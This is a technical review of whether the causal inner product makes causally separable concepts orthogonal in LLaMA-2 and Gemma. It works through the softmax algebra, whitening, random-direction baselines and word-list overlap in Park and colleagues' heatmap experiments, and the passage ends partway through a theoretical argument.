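# Empirical Tests of Causal-Inner-Product Orthogonality in LLaMA and Gemma Models

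## What the causal inner product is and what a test of it can show

The causal inner product is a rule for measuring angles between concepts inside a large language model. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) proposed it in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. The linear representation hypothesis is that a model encodes a high-level concept, such as the language of a text or the sex of the person it describes, as a direction in a vector space. If this is true, researchers can detect or alter a concept in a model with simple linear algebra. Some of that algebra, including cosine similarity and projection, requires a choice of how to measure angles.

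Using the causal inner product, Park and colleagues found that concepts that can vary independently lie at nearly right angles in two families of open language models, Meta's LLaMA-2 and Google's Gemma. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) then extended the approach to hierarchies such as animal, mammal and dog. A critique, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), reported similar results for nonsense categories and for random, untrained vectors. To judge between them, we need to know what the angles measure and how often right angles occur by chance.

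### Two kinds of vector and the softmax

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Its layers turn the text so far, x, into a context embedding, λ(x), a vector of d numbers taken at the last layer and the last position. The model also stores an unembedding vector, γ(y), for every token y in its vocabulary, again with d numbers. The dot product of the two is the token's logit, a raw score, and the softmax function converts all the logits into probabilities:

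P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y′)), with the sum running over every token y′.

LLaMA-2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and d = 4,096, while Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens and d = 2,048. The theory does not cover a model's earlier layers. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) stress this limit in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* because other researchers often cite the results when they work on intermediate layers.

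Now take any invertible matrix A and any fixed vector β. Replace each γ(y) by Aγ(y) + β and each λ(x) by A⁻ᵀλ(x), where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A's transpose. The new logit is

(A⁻ᵀλ(x))ᵀ(Aγ(y) + β) = λ(x)ᵀγ(y) + λ(x)ᵀA⁻¹β.

The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax and no probability changes.

The angles do change. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) sends the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. The training objective depends on the vectors only through the probabilities, so it has the same value with or without the right angle. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) generalises this into a rule that a geometric quantity is a property of the parameters, not of the model, if rewriting the parameters can change it without changing the model's function.

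Even when a training objective does not fix the angles between vectors, initialisation and the optimiser may well favour some arrangements, so trained models need not end up with arbitrary angles. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) gives theoretical reasons to expect nearly perpendicular vectors for unrelated concepts even under the Euclidean inner product (the ordinary dot product of the untransformed vectors), though its conditions can fail in real models.

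### Concepts as differences between words

Park and colleagues treat a concept as something about the output that can change while everything else stays put. They restrict themselves to concepts with two values and give each an order, as in male⇒female. A counterfactual pair is two words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen". The softmax explains why the difference between their vectors matters. When one divides the probability of "queen" by that of "king", the denominators cancel, leaving

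log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)ᵀ(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

The difference vector therefore determines how any context shifts the odds between the two words. If male⇒female has a linear representation, the difference vectors for "man" and "woman" and for "actor" and "actress" should point in the same direction, but in real models they do so only roughly. Park and colleagues compute the concept direction by averaging the differences over a concept's word pairs and scaling the result to length one.

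Averaging also helps with an ambiguity that Golechha and colleagues point out. "King" and "queen" differ in sex, but also in their first letter and in their rank in a deck of cards, and a single pair cannot separate these differences. Averaging over varied pairs reduces the effect of incidental differences but may not eliminate it. Some concepts have no suitable pairs at all. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives truthfulness as an example.

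Two concepts are causally separable if each can change freely without changing the other. Sex and language are separable because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because a word cannot move from English into both French and Russian at once. People can judge separability from language alone, without looking at a model's vectors, and a test of orthogonality depends on this independence.

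### The definition and the estimate

An inner product on these vectors has the form ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric positive definite matrix. Setting M to the identity gives the Euclidean inner product. Park and colleagues define a causal inner product as any inner product under which the directions of causally separable concepts are orthogonal.

Separable concepts are therefore orthogonal under the causal inner product by definition, and no experiment could refute this. An experiment can only test whether a particular M, computed without reference to the concepts, makes them orthogonal. Park and colleagues propose M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors.

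The definition requires the inner product to be zero for separable concepts but places no requirement on other pairs. Golechha and colleagues object that an inner product giving zero for every pair of different vectors would qualify. No inner product can do that, because a nonzero vector is never perpendicular to its double, but the underlying concern is fair. A table full of zeros would satisfy the definition without showing anything about meaning, so a convincing test also needs pairs whose inner products should be away from zero and are.

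The definition is useful for steering, which means changing a model's output by adding a vector to its context embedding. Let u be the direction of male⇒female and v the direction of English⇒French. Adding Mu to λ(x) shifts the log-odds of "roi" against "king" in proportion to (Mu)ᵀv = uᵀMv, which is zero for separable concepts. It shifts the log-odds of "queen" against "king" in proportion to uᵀMu, which is positive. Multiplying by M thus turns a direction among words into a direction among contexts that changes one concept without changing the other, at least as measured by these log-odds.

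To find M, Park and colleagues rely on an assumption about the vocabulary. In principle one could instead collect thousands of concept directions and solve for the matrix that makes the separable ones perpendicular, but they judged this infeasible. They assume that if a and b are the context directions of two separable concepts, then aᵀγ and bᵀγ are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. For example, if we draw a token uniformly at random, so that a rare word counts as much as a common one, learning that it is French reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption applies only to the list of tokens, and the two concepts may well be correlated in actual French and English texts.

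The estimate comes from their Theorem 3.4. Suppose a causal inner product M exists and the directions of d mutually separable concepts form a basis of the space. Let G be the matrix whose columns are these directions, each scaled to length one under M.

1. By the definition, GᵀMG = I. Hence M⁻¹ = GGᵀ and GᵀM = G⁻¹.
2. The columns of MG are the context directions of the d concepts. By the assumption, their scores across the vocabulary are uncorrelated, so GᵀM Cov(γ) MG is a diagonal matrix. Write it as D⁻¹.
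3. Substituting G⁻¹ for GᵀM gives Cov(γ) = GD⁻¹Gᵀ, or equivalently GᵀCov(γ)⁻¹G = D.
4. If D = I, then Cov(γ) = GGᵀ = M⁻¹, and so M = Cov(γ)⁻¹.

The argument does not require the last step, setting D to the identity. For d = 4,096, a symmetric matrix has 8,390,656 free entries, and making 4,096 concepts mutually perpendicular imposes 8,386,560 conditions. That leaves 4,096 degrees of freedom, one for each diagonal entry of D. Park and colleagues state that they have no principle for picking D. Their choice gives every concept in the basis the same variance across the vocabulary.

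Step 3 shows that, if the assumptions hold, Cov(γ)⁻¹ makes the d concepts perpendicular whatever the true D is. But the choice of M affects the size of the nonzero cosines. Suppose a third concept is the sum of two basis concepts with equal lengths. Its cosine with either of them is 0.71. Under another admissible M that weights the first concept four times as heavily as the second, its cosine with the first rises to 0.89. The apparent overlap between two related concepts is therefore partly a matter of convention.

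The estimate gives the same angles for every equivalent version of the model, whether or not causal separability holds. If γ is replaced by Aγ + β, the covariance becomes A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, and the matrices A cancel out of uᵀCov(γ)⁻¹v. The Euclidean inner product lacks this invariance, which is a reason to prefer Cov(γ)⁻¹. But the invariance also holds for meaningless directions, so it is not evidence about concepts.

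Park and colleagues also checked the assumption itself. Using M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, they computed the context directions for male⇒female and English⇒French, scored all 32,000 LLaMA-2 tokens on both, and found the scores uncorrelated. For two verb inflections, which are not separable, the scores were correlated. These results repeat the inner-product measurement, so they don't independently support the assumption. The covariance between the two sets of scores is uᵀCov(γ)⁻¹ Cov(γ) Cov(γ)⁻¹v, which reduces to uᵀCov(γ)⁻¹v, the inner product that the check was meant to justify.

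Later authors have computed the causal inner product differently. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) uses a chosen set of tokens, does not subtract the mean, and adds a small regularising term before inverting the matrix. Two papers that report "the causal inner product" may therefore have used different matrices.

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the original authors, moves some way from a single fixed matrix. It argues that the natural geometry of the space is not flat and that the relevant covariance, Cov[γ | λ], weights each token by its probability in the current context. When λ is the zero vector, all logits are zero and all tokens are equally likely, so this covariance equals Cov(γ). The 2024 matrix therefore describes the geometry only at that point. Angles measured with it summarise the vocabulary and may be a poor guide to the geometry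 near a particular sentence's λ.

### A worked example with four words

Most of the experiments apply the estimate through whitening, a transformation that centres the unembedding vectors and multiplies them by a matrix root:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ]).

Here E[γ] is the average unembedding vector. After the transformation, the covariance is the identity, and the dot product of two transformed concept directions equals their inner product under Cov(γ)⁻¹. Centring does not change a concept direction built from word pairs, because the mean cancels when one vector is subtracted from the other. It does matter for hierarchies, where the vector for "animal" is built from word vectors rather than from differences between them.

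Imagine a vocabulary of four words in two dimensions, with the vectors in the second column below.

| Word | Original | Centred | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | (−2, −1) | (−1.34, −0.45) |
| queen | (2, 0) | (0, −1) | (0.45, −1.34) |
| roi | (2, 2) | (0, 1) | (−0.45, 1.34) |
| reine | (4, 2) | (2, 1) | (1.34, 0.45) |

In the original space, male⇒female is (2, 0) for both pairs and English⇒French is (2, 2) for both. The angle between them is 45 degrees, with a cosine of 0.71. The covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying (2, 2) by the inverse gives (0, 2), whose dot product with (2, 0) is zero. Whitening therefore makes the two concepts orthogonal and turns the slanted parallelogram into a square.

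This is the intended behaviour, but whitening also makes the diagonals of the square orthogonal. The contrasts king⇒reine and queen⇒roi each change sex and language together, so they are not separable concepts, yet their cosine falls from 0.45 before whitening to exactly zero after it. The example is extreme because it has only four words in two dimensions. LLaMA-2-7B has about eight tokens for every dimension and Gemma-2B about 125, and whitening cannot make that many vectors mutually perpendicular.

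### How close to zero chance comes

Two directions drawn at random in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. If we rotate the space so that one of them lies along the first axis, the cosine between them is the first coordinate of the other. The squares of that direction's d coordinates add up to one, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The cosine has mean zero, so its standard deviation is 1/√d, a result Golechha and colleagues also derive.

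The cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, in LLaMA-2-7B and about 0.022 in Gemma-2B. Roughly 95 per cent of random pairs have cosines within two standard deviations of zero, or within 0.031 in LLaMA-2-7B and 0.044 in Gemma-2B. The main experiment on LLaMA-2 compares 27 concepts, which form 351 pairs. On average, 351 random pairs would include about one with a cosine larger than 0.047 in absolute value.

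A cosine of 0.02 between male⇒female and English⇒French is therefore no evidence that the model represents sex and language separately. Chance cannot explain a cosine of 0.3 between two other concepts, which in LLaMA-2-7B is about 19 standard deviations from zero.

### Rival explanations for a right angle

The simplest rival explanation for near-zero cosines is high dimension. If arbitrary directions give cosines of about 0.02, so will the directions of separable concepts, whether or not the model has learned anything about separability. Lee and colleagues conclude that this observation weakened the original claim. It also means that a near-zero inner product isn't enough to show that two concepts are separable. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats such values as a sign of approximate separability, but the definition says only that separable concepts have an inner product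 of zero, and random directions also come close to zero. Golechha and colleagues ask for cosines clearly below those of random directions before crediting the model with having learned separability. That would be persuasive, but it is a hard standard to meet with directions averaged from a few dozen noisy word pairs. Large cosines where the concepts' meanings predict them would also be persuasive.

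Whitening could produce the right angles by itself. Unembedding vectors usually vary much more along some directions than others, which pushes typical cosines above 1/√d. Whitening equalises the variance and brings the cosines down towards 1/√d for any vocabulary, trained or random. Ruling out this explanation requires a comparison in which the vectors go through the same transformation but no longer correspond to meanings. Yao and colleagues see the whole dispute as one over which inner product supports the claim of orthogonality, and the two sides do disagree about which whitening to use.

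The way concept vectors are estimated can move their cosines towards zero or away from it. Estimation error pulls cosines towards zero. If a concept has no consistent direction in the model, the average over its word pairs is mostly noise, which is nearly perpendicular to everything. Words shared between concepts push cosines away from zero. For example, one concept might run from a verb's base form to its "-s" form and another from the base form to its "-ing" form, using the same verbs. If every word form is given a random vector of equal length, perpendicular to all the others, the two averages have a cosine of 0.5 because both subtract the same base forms, even though the vectors contain no grammatical information.

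With hierarchies, the overlap produces right angles instead. Suppose three word vectors are perpendicular and have length one, the parent category's vector is their average, and the child category contains only the first word. The parent's dot products with the child and with itself are both 1/3, so the parent is exactly perpendicular to the difference between child and parent. Park and colleagues predict this relation for animal and mammal, but here it holds whatever the three words mean.

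## Twenty-seven word-pair concepts in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues first tested Cov(γ)⁻¹ on LLaMA-2-7B, which Meta trained on two trillion tokens, 90 per cent of them English. They chose 27 concepts and computed a direction for each from pairs of words. They checked whether the pairs for each concept point roughly the same way, since otherwise the concept has no direction to measure, and whether the directions of separable concepts are perpendicular to each other.

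### The word lists

The table lists the concepts, with the number of word pairs for each in brackets. "3pSg" stands for the third-person singular of a verb ("adds"), "Ving" for the "-ing" form and "Ved" for the past form.

| Group | Concepts and number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Verb inflection | verb⇒3pSg (32), verb⇒Ving (31), verb⇒Ved (47), Ving⇒3pSg (27), Ving⇒Ved (34), 3pSg⇒Ved (29) |
| Words built from verbs | verb⇒V+able (6), verb⇒V+er (14), verb⇒V+tion (8), verb⇒V+ment (11) |
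| Adjectives | adj⇒un+adj (5), adj⇒adj+ly (18), adj⇒comparative (19), adj⇒superlative (9), small⇒big (20) |
| Nouns and pronouns | noun⇒plural (63), thing⇒color (21), thing⇒part (13), country⇒capital (15), male⇒female (11), pronoun⇒possessive (4) |
| Capitals and frequency | lower⇒upper (34), frequent⇒infrequent (32) |
| Languages | English⇒French (46), French⇒German (35), French⇒Spanish (35), German⇒Spanish (22) |

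According to the paper's main text, 22 of the concepts come from the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), a collection of 40 linguistic relations with 50 word pairs each. The other five are the four language pairs and frequent⇒infrequent, which matches a common word with a less common synonym, such as "bad" with "terrible". According to the appendix, however, ChatGPT-4 wrote the pairs for those five concepts and for small⇒big, pronoun⇒possessive and lower⇒upper. The countries and capitals came from a separate file, which leaves 18 lists from BATS.

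Most of the lists are short because the method needs single-token words. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the whole word has no unembedding vector and the method excludes the pair "prince" and "princess". Male⇒female keeps 11 pairs, and adj⇒un+adj keeps only five. Noun⇒plural has more pairs than any one BATS relation, presumably because BATS lists regular and irregular plurals separately. The median concept has 21 pairs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* lists the restriction to two-valued concepts with single-token pairs as one of the method's main limits.

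Some tokens that pass the filter are also pieces of other words. "Bas" and "est" are French for "down" and "east", but LLaMA-2 also uses them to build "basalt" and "estuary", so the vector for "est" reflects English contexts unrelated to the French word. Park and colleagues could not correct for this and write that it adds a lot of noise.

### Do the pairs of one concept agree?

For a concept W with n pairs, and with ⟨·,·⟩_C standing for the causal inner product, the average difference γ̃_W and the concept direction γ̄_W are:

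γ̃_W = (1/n) Σ [γ(yᵢ(1)) − γ(yᵢ(0))], and γ̄_W = γ̃_W / √⟨γ̃_W, γ̃_W⟩_C.

Here yᵢ(0) and yᵢ(1) are the two words of the i-th pair, such as "king" and "queen". Each pair's difference is included in the average γ̄_W, so it will point along γ̄_W to some extent even if the concept is meaningless. This biases the natural check, which is to project each difference onto γ̄_W and see whether the result is large and positive.

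The size of this effect follows from whitening, though Park and colleagues do not calculate it. Whitened token vectors have variance one along each of the d = 4,096 dimensions, so their average squared length is 4,096 and a typical token has length 64. The difference between two unrelated tokens has length about √(2d), or 90. The average of n unrelated differences has length about 90/√n, and each of the n differences has a projection of about 90/√n onto that average. Even when the pairs share no concept, the projection is therefore about 45 for a list of four pairs and 11 for a list of 63.

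Park and colleagues avoid the problem with leave-one-out projections. They recompute the direction without the pair in question, then project the pair onto it. For comparison, they project the differences between 100,000 random pairs of words. Whitening also determines the spread of these random projections. Each token has a variance of one along any direction, so the difference between two tokens has a variance of two, and the standard deviation is 1.4 for every concept. A held-out pair with a projection of 10 is therefore about seven standard deviations from the centre.

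For 26 of the 27 concepts, the counterfactual pairs lie well to the right of the random ones. The exception is thing⇒part, which includes pairs such as "bus" and "seats". Park and colleagues conclude that this concept has no linear representation, though in the appendix they are more guarded and write that "some concepts, such as" thing⇒part are not encoded. The failure makes sense, because the difference between a bus and its seats has little in common with the difference between a bird and its feathers. It also makes the other results more believable, since the procedure evidently does not find a direction in every list of word pairs.

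The success of thing⇒color is doubtful because its pairs run from an object to its colour, and there are far fewer colours than objects. BATS matches "rose", "peony" and "blood" with "red", and "paper", "toothpaste" and "fridge" with "white". Leaving out one pair that ends in "red" does not remove "red" from the average when other pairs also end in it. If the 21 pairs used seven colour words three times each, and all whitened tokens were perpendicular vectors of length 64, a held-out pair would have a projection of about 14. That is ten times the spread of the random pairs, although these vectors contain no information about colour. Leaving out every pair that shares a word with the held-out one would fix this. The problem does not affect country⇒capital, where each country and each capital should occur only once.

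*Linear Representation Hypothesis & Geometry of LLMs*, a poster by Park, Choe and Veitch, reports that counterfactual pairs are more parallel to the concept direction than random pairs are. The comparison with random pairs matters because the counterfactual pairs are far from parallel in absolute terms. Suppose each difference consists of a shared part of length 15, which is about the scale of the published histograms, plus unrelated variation of length 90. The cosine between one pair and the true concept direction is then 0.16, and the cosine between two pairs, say "king" to "queen" and "actor" to "actress", is 0.027. The typical cosine between random directions is 0.016. On this model, a concept is a weak shared component that can be detected only by averaging many pairs.

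### The heatmap

Park and colleagues computed the absolute inner product |⟨γ̄_W, γ̄_Z⟩_C| for all 351 pairs of the 27 concept directions and plotted the values in a heatmap. If the estimate works, the values for pairs of separable concepts should be close to zero.

Most pairs of concepts have a causal inner product near zero. Park and colleagues give male⇒female and English⇒French as an example in their slides on the experiment. The cells that stand out form blocks along the diagonal, where related concepts are next to each other. The first ten concepts, which all involve verbs, make up one block, and the four language pairs at the end make up another. English⇒French has a high inner product with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish but is nearly perpendicular to German⇒Spanish, which Park and colleagues note does not involve French.

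Park and colleagues explain the blocks by proposing that concepts with related meanings have related directions. They explain some cells outside the blocks in a similar way. Lower⇒upper, the change from "always" to "Always", has a noticeable inner product with every language pair except French⇒Spanish. They suggest this is because French and Spanish have similar rules for capital letters, while German capitalises all nouns and English only proper nouns.

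A cell tests the theory only if its two concepts are causally separable, and Park and colleagues do not label in advance which of the 351 pairs qualify. Male⇒female and noun⇒plural are separable, as "actor", "actress", "actors" and "actresses" show. No such set of four words exists for country⇒capital and verb⇒Ving. The first version of the paper, from November 2023, gave verb tense and noun plurality as an example of concepts that are not separable, because they apply to different types of word. The current version omits that sentence. By that standard, the theory makes no prediction about a large share of the near-zero cells. Summaries tend to miss this. Lee and colleagues describe the result as mutual orthogonality among causally separable concepts and list male⇒female and country⇒capital among the examples, although "Austria" and "Vienna" have no feminine counterparts.

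The paper also doesn't run random or shuffled words through the same procedure as a control. Random directions would leave most of the grid blank too, because their cosines are too small to see on a colour scale that runs up to 1.

The authors compared the result with the Euclidean inner product and, in the paper's first version, also with an arbitrary one. For the arbitrary inner product, they set M = AᵀA, where the entries of A are absolute values of draws from a standard normal distribution. They found that it did not reflect the semantic structure at all. But this choice of M makes almost any vectors look related. Since all the entries of A are positive, M stretches the space enormously along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), and most vectors have some component in that direction. Under this M, the average absolute cosine between two random directions is about 0.36. The heatmap would look cluttered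 for any 27 directions, so the contrast with it is not evidence that Cov(γ)⁻¹ has captured meaning.

That leaves the cells that are not zero as evidence. Chance cannot explain them, but the word lists might.

### Words that appear in more than one list

Verb⇒3pSg and verb⇒Ving both subtract base verbs such as "add", and this shared subtraction alone can give them a cosine of 0.5. The word-pair lists differ in length and may overlap only partly, and Park and colleagues do not calculate the effect for such lists.

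Suppose all whitened tokens are perpendicular vectors of equal length L, so that no word resembles any other. One concept has n pairs (a, b), another has m pairs (a, c), and k of the starting words a appear in both lists.

1. The average of the n differences b − a combines 2n perpendicular vectors, each divided by n. Its squared length is 2L²/n. For the other concept it is 2L²/m.
2. In the inner product of the two averages, every term vanishes except those for the k common words. Each of these enters both averages with a minus sign and contributes L²/(nm).
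3. The cosine is therefore (kL²/nm) / √((2L²/n)(2L²/m)), which simplifies to k / (2√(nm)).

When two concepts have identical lists of starting words (k = n = m), the cosine is the 0.5 above. If the shared word ends one pair and starts the other, as French words do in English⇒French and French⇒Spanish, the cosine is negative. The heatmap shows absolute values, so it does not distinguish positive from negative cosines.

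The next table applies the formula to the actual list lengths, assuming that the shorter list overlaps with the longer one completely.

| Concepts | Pairs | Form in common | Largest absolute cosine from shared words |
|---|---|---|---|
| verb⇒3pSg, verb⇒Ving | 32, 31 | base verb | 0.49 |
| verb⇒3pSg, verb⇒Ved | 32, 47 | base verb | 0.41 |
| verb⇒3pSg, Ving⇒Ved | 32, 34 | none | 0 |
| adj⇒comparative, adj⇒superlative | 19, 9 | base adjective | 0.34 |
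| English⇒French, French⇒German | 46, 35 | French word | 0.44 |
| French⇒German, French⇒Spanish | 35, 35 | French word | 0.50 |
| English⇒French, German⇒Spanish | 46, 22 | none | 0 |

These values match much of what Park and colleagues describe, including the detail that English⇒French is nearly perpendicular to German⇒Spanish but not to the other two language pairs.

The verb lists certainly overlap, but the paper prints only one example per concept, which isn't enough to determine k. Even those examples repeat words. "Accept" starts the examples for verb⇒3pSg, verb⇒Ved and verb⇒V+able. "Adding" occurs in the examples for verb⇒Ving, Ving⇒3pSg and Ving⇒Ved, and "bad" starts the examples for adj⇒comparative, adj⇒superlative and frequent⇒infrequent. BATS also reuses verbs, pairing "believe" with "believing" in one list and with "believed" in another.

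The French words printed for the language pairs, "avril", "ami" and "année", are all different. Some French words probably still repeat across pairs, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens built mostly for English has a limited number of whole French words. If English⇒French and French⇒Spanish shared even ten French words, their absolute cosine would be 0.12, about eight times the random-direction baseline.

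The six verb inflection concepts are the six possible contrasts among four forms of a verb ("add", "adds", "adding" and "added"). With the same verbs in every list, the direction for Ving⇒3pSg before scaling equals the direction for verb⇒3pSg minus the direction for verb⇒Ving. Three such nonzero vectors cannot all be perpendicular to each other under any inner product. Four forms allow only three independent contrasts, so some of the six directions must overlap, and part of the verb block would appear in any model, trained or not.

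None of this refutes the semantic explanation, which predicts much the same numbers. Suppose the lists share no words, but every French word vector contains the same "French" component f, every English one a component e, and every Spanish one a component s, all perpendicular and equally long. Then English⇒French is f − e, French⇒Spanish is s − f, and their cosine is −1/2. Sharing a language thus has the same effect as sharing words, so the heatmap cannot distinguish the two. Distinguishing them would require lists with no words in common.

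### Noise from short lists

Shared words inflate some cells, while noise shrinks others, possibly enough to hide a real relation between concepts. Park and colleagues do not estimate the shrinkage either, but the model with a common component of length 15 allows a rough calculation.

Write each whitened difference in a concept's list as su + ε. Here u is the true concept direction with length one, s is the length of the signal, and ε is the part peculiar to the pair, with length √(2d), or about 90. Averaging over n pairs leaves su unchanged. The ε terms are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the squared length of their average is 2d/n. The averaged vector therefore has length √(s² + 2d/n), and its cosine with the true direction u is

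r(n) = s / √(s² + 2d/n).

If two concepts have a true cosine of c and their lists share no words, the measured cosine averages about c × r(n) × r(m). With s = 15, r(n) takes the following values.

| Number of pairs | Example | r(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | pronoun⇒possessive | 0.31 |
| 11 | male⇒female | 0.48 |
| 21 | thing⇒color | 0.60 |
| 35 | French⇒German | 0.70 |
| 46 | English⇒French | 0.75 |
| 63 | noun⇒plural | 0.80 |

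If two concepts have a true cosine of 0.5, and one has four word pairs and the other has 63, the measured cosine is 0.5 × 0.31 × 0.80, or about 0.13. Even if pronoun⇒possessive and adj⇒un+adj, which have four and five pairs, had identical directions, their measured cosine would be attenuated to 0.11 and they would look nearly orthogonal on the heatmap.

The result depends on the assumed signal length, s = 15. If the signal were twice as long, the cosine of 0.13 would become 0.26. Real concepts surely differ in signal strength, and the spelling rule behind lower⇒upper may well be more regular than the relation behind small⇒big. One could estimate s for each concept from its leave-one-out projections, but these are too small when the list is short. With s = 15, the average projection of a held-out pair is about 4 for a list of four pairs and about 12 for a list of 63.

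When two concepts subtract the same base verbs, their averages also share some noise, which does not cancel in the inner product. Suppose that verb⇒3pSg and verb⇒Ving have 31 base verbs in common and that s = 15. If their true directions are perpendicular, the shared words alone give a measured cosine of 0.26. If the true cosine is 0.5, the measured cosine is 0.23 without shared words and 0.50 with them. Without a count of the shared words, a dark cell in the verb block could reflect any of these cases.

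### Which cells still carry information

The cells for capital letters are the most reliable. Lower⇒upper has pairs such as "always" and "Always", which are unlikely to appear in a list of French and German translations, and noise would only weaken the relation. The printed examples also show where the relation comes from. French⇒German adds a capital letter ("ami" to "Freund"), while German⇒Spanish ("Arbeit" to "trabajo") and English⇒French ("April" to "avril") remove one. French⇒Spanish leaves the case unchanged ("année" to "año"), and it is the only language pair with no noticeable inner product with lower⇒upper. The capital in "Freund" evidently has something in common with the capital in "Always", and chance does not explain this regularity in the model.

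But language and capitalisation are causally separable, since "king", "King", "roi" and "Roi" all exist, so the theory requires these cells to be zero. The problem is probably the word lists, which change language and capitalisation together, rather than the inner product. Testing a list of German verbs and adjectives, which are not capitalised, would be a simple way to check.

Near-zero cells are also somewhat informative when both concepts have many word pairs. Noun⇒plural has 63 pairs and English⇒French has 46, so a true cosine of 0.5 between them would appear as 0.30, which is easy to see. A near-zero cell there rules out a strong overlap between the two concepts under this inner product, although random directions would also produce one. Near-zero cells for pronoun⇒possessive, adj⇒un+adj and verb⇒V+able rule out very little, because each of these concepts has only four to six pairs.

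Something other than chance produces the verb and language blocks, but shared words could account for a good part of their strength, and possibly most of it in the verb block. A fairly small experiment could settle this. It would split the 31 verbs behind verb⇒Ving, using 16 to estimate verb⇒3pSg and the other 15 to estimate verb⇒Ving. If the block comes only from shared words, the cosine should fall to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.016. If the true cosine is 0.5 and the signal length is 15, the measured cosine should be about 0.15, more than nine standard deviations higher. Park and colleagues do not report such a split for the 27 concepts.

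## The ordinary inner product, probing and steering as checks

Park and colleagues ran four more checks on the same concepts. They compared Cov(γ)⁻¹ with the Euclidean inner product, used a concept direction to tell French text from Spanish, steered LLaMA-2 from "king" to "queen", and looked for correlations between concepts across the vocabulary. A check adds evidence only if it could have failed while the heatmap stayed the same, and the softmax algebra rules this out for some of the four.

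### Euclidean and whitened heatmaps

In LLaMA-2-7B, most separable concepts are already nearly orthogonal under the Euclidean inner product. Park and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that initialisation, or a regularising effect of training, gives the unembedding vectors a roughly isotropic covariance, meaning similar variance in every direction. If Cov(γ) were exactly a multiple of the identity matrix, its inverse would be too, and the Euclidean and causal inner products would give identical cosines. Most of the near-zero cells in LLaMA-2 therefore don't depend on whitening.

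This is consistent with the theory. Setting M = I in Theorem 3.4 gives GGᵀ = I and GᵀCov(γ)⁻¹G = D, so the Euclidean inner product can be causal if the concept directions are perpendicular principal axes of the covariance. When the covariance is isotropic, any set of perpendicular directions meets this condition.

Whitening changes two parts of the LLaMA-2 heatmap. Frequent⇒infrequent has large Euclidean inner products with many separable concepts, and whitening makes them much smaller. English⇒French has small Euclidean inner products with the other language pairs, and whitening raises those with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish. The second change is more interesting because a method that only pushed all cosines towards zero would not produce it.

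Both changes could occur if English⇒French had a large component for word rarity and the vocabulary varied most along that component, though Park and colleagues do not test for this. Let e, f, g and q be perpendicular unit vectors for English, French, German and word rarity. LLaMA-2's training data contained far more English than French, so English⇒French might be f − e + 3q, while French⇒German is g − f. The absolute Euclidean cosine between these two directions is 0.21, and the cosine between English⇒French and q is 0.90. If the standard deviation of the vocabulary is ten times as large along q as along the other directions, whitening shrinks 3q to 0.3q relative to the other components. The first cosine then rises to 0.49 and the second falls to 0.21.

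In this example, the Euclidean inner product reflects the fact that the French words in the lists are rarer than the English ones. Whitening hides this difference by giving rarity less weight. A researcher may want that, but it doesn't show how the model separates language from frequency.

In Gemma-2B the two heatmaps differ much more. Park and colleagues report that the Euclidean inner product does not capture semantics there, while the causal inner product still works. They suggest that the origin of the space may be meaningful in Gemma, because the model uses the same vectors to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. But the origin alone cannot explain the heatmap, because a concept direction is an average of differences between word vectors, and moving the origin doesn't change those differences. Sharing the vectors might still matter, since training them for both uses might make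 their covariance less even.

Uneven variance would be enough to clutter the Euclidean heatmap. If a single direction carried a fifth of the total variance of Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors, the difference between two random words would have, on average, a fifth of its squared length along that direction. Two unrelated differences would then have a typical cosine of about 0.2, nine times the 0.022 expected for random directions. Whitening would remove this overlap even if the direction had no meaning. The Gemma comparison shows that the choice of inner product matters in practice, and the Euclidean inner product is a more serious alternative than the arbitrary one in the paper's first version. However, the comparison does not show that whitening works because it respects causal separability.

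*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break vectors down into a small number of reusable features, on an unembedding matrix with and without whitening. The features from the unwhitened matrix were completely different and seemed to have no coherent meaning. This supports whitening the matrix before training a sparse autoencoder, which may otherwise mostly fit a few high-variance directions, but it provides little evidence about the angles between separable concepts.

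### Why training might favour right angles

Since the softmax does not fix the angles, the Euclidean result in LLaMA-2 needs an explanation. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues offer one in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. In their simplified model, each token is a list of yes-or-no values, one for each concept, and a context settles some values and leaves others open. For example, the context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but leaves the sex open.

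Take two concepts, i and j, that are statistically independent, and suppose the model has learned the correct probabilities.

1. Learning j does not change the odds on i. Two tokens that differ only in i therefore have the same log-odds in a context that settles j as in an otherwise identical context that leaves j open.
2. Each of these log-odds is the dot product of the token difference with the context embedding. Subtracting one from the other shows that the token difference for i is perpendicular to the context difference for j.
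3. If j has the same direction among contexts as among tokens, the token differences for i and j are perpendicular to each other under the Euclidean inner product.

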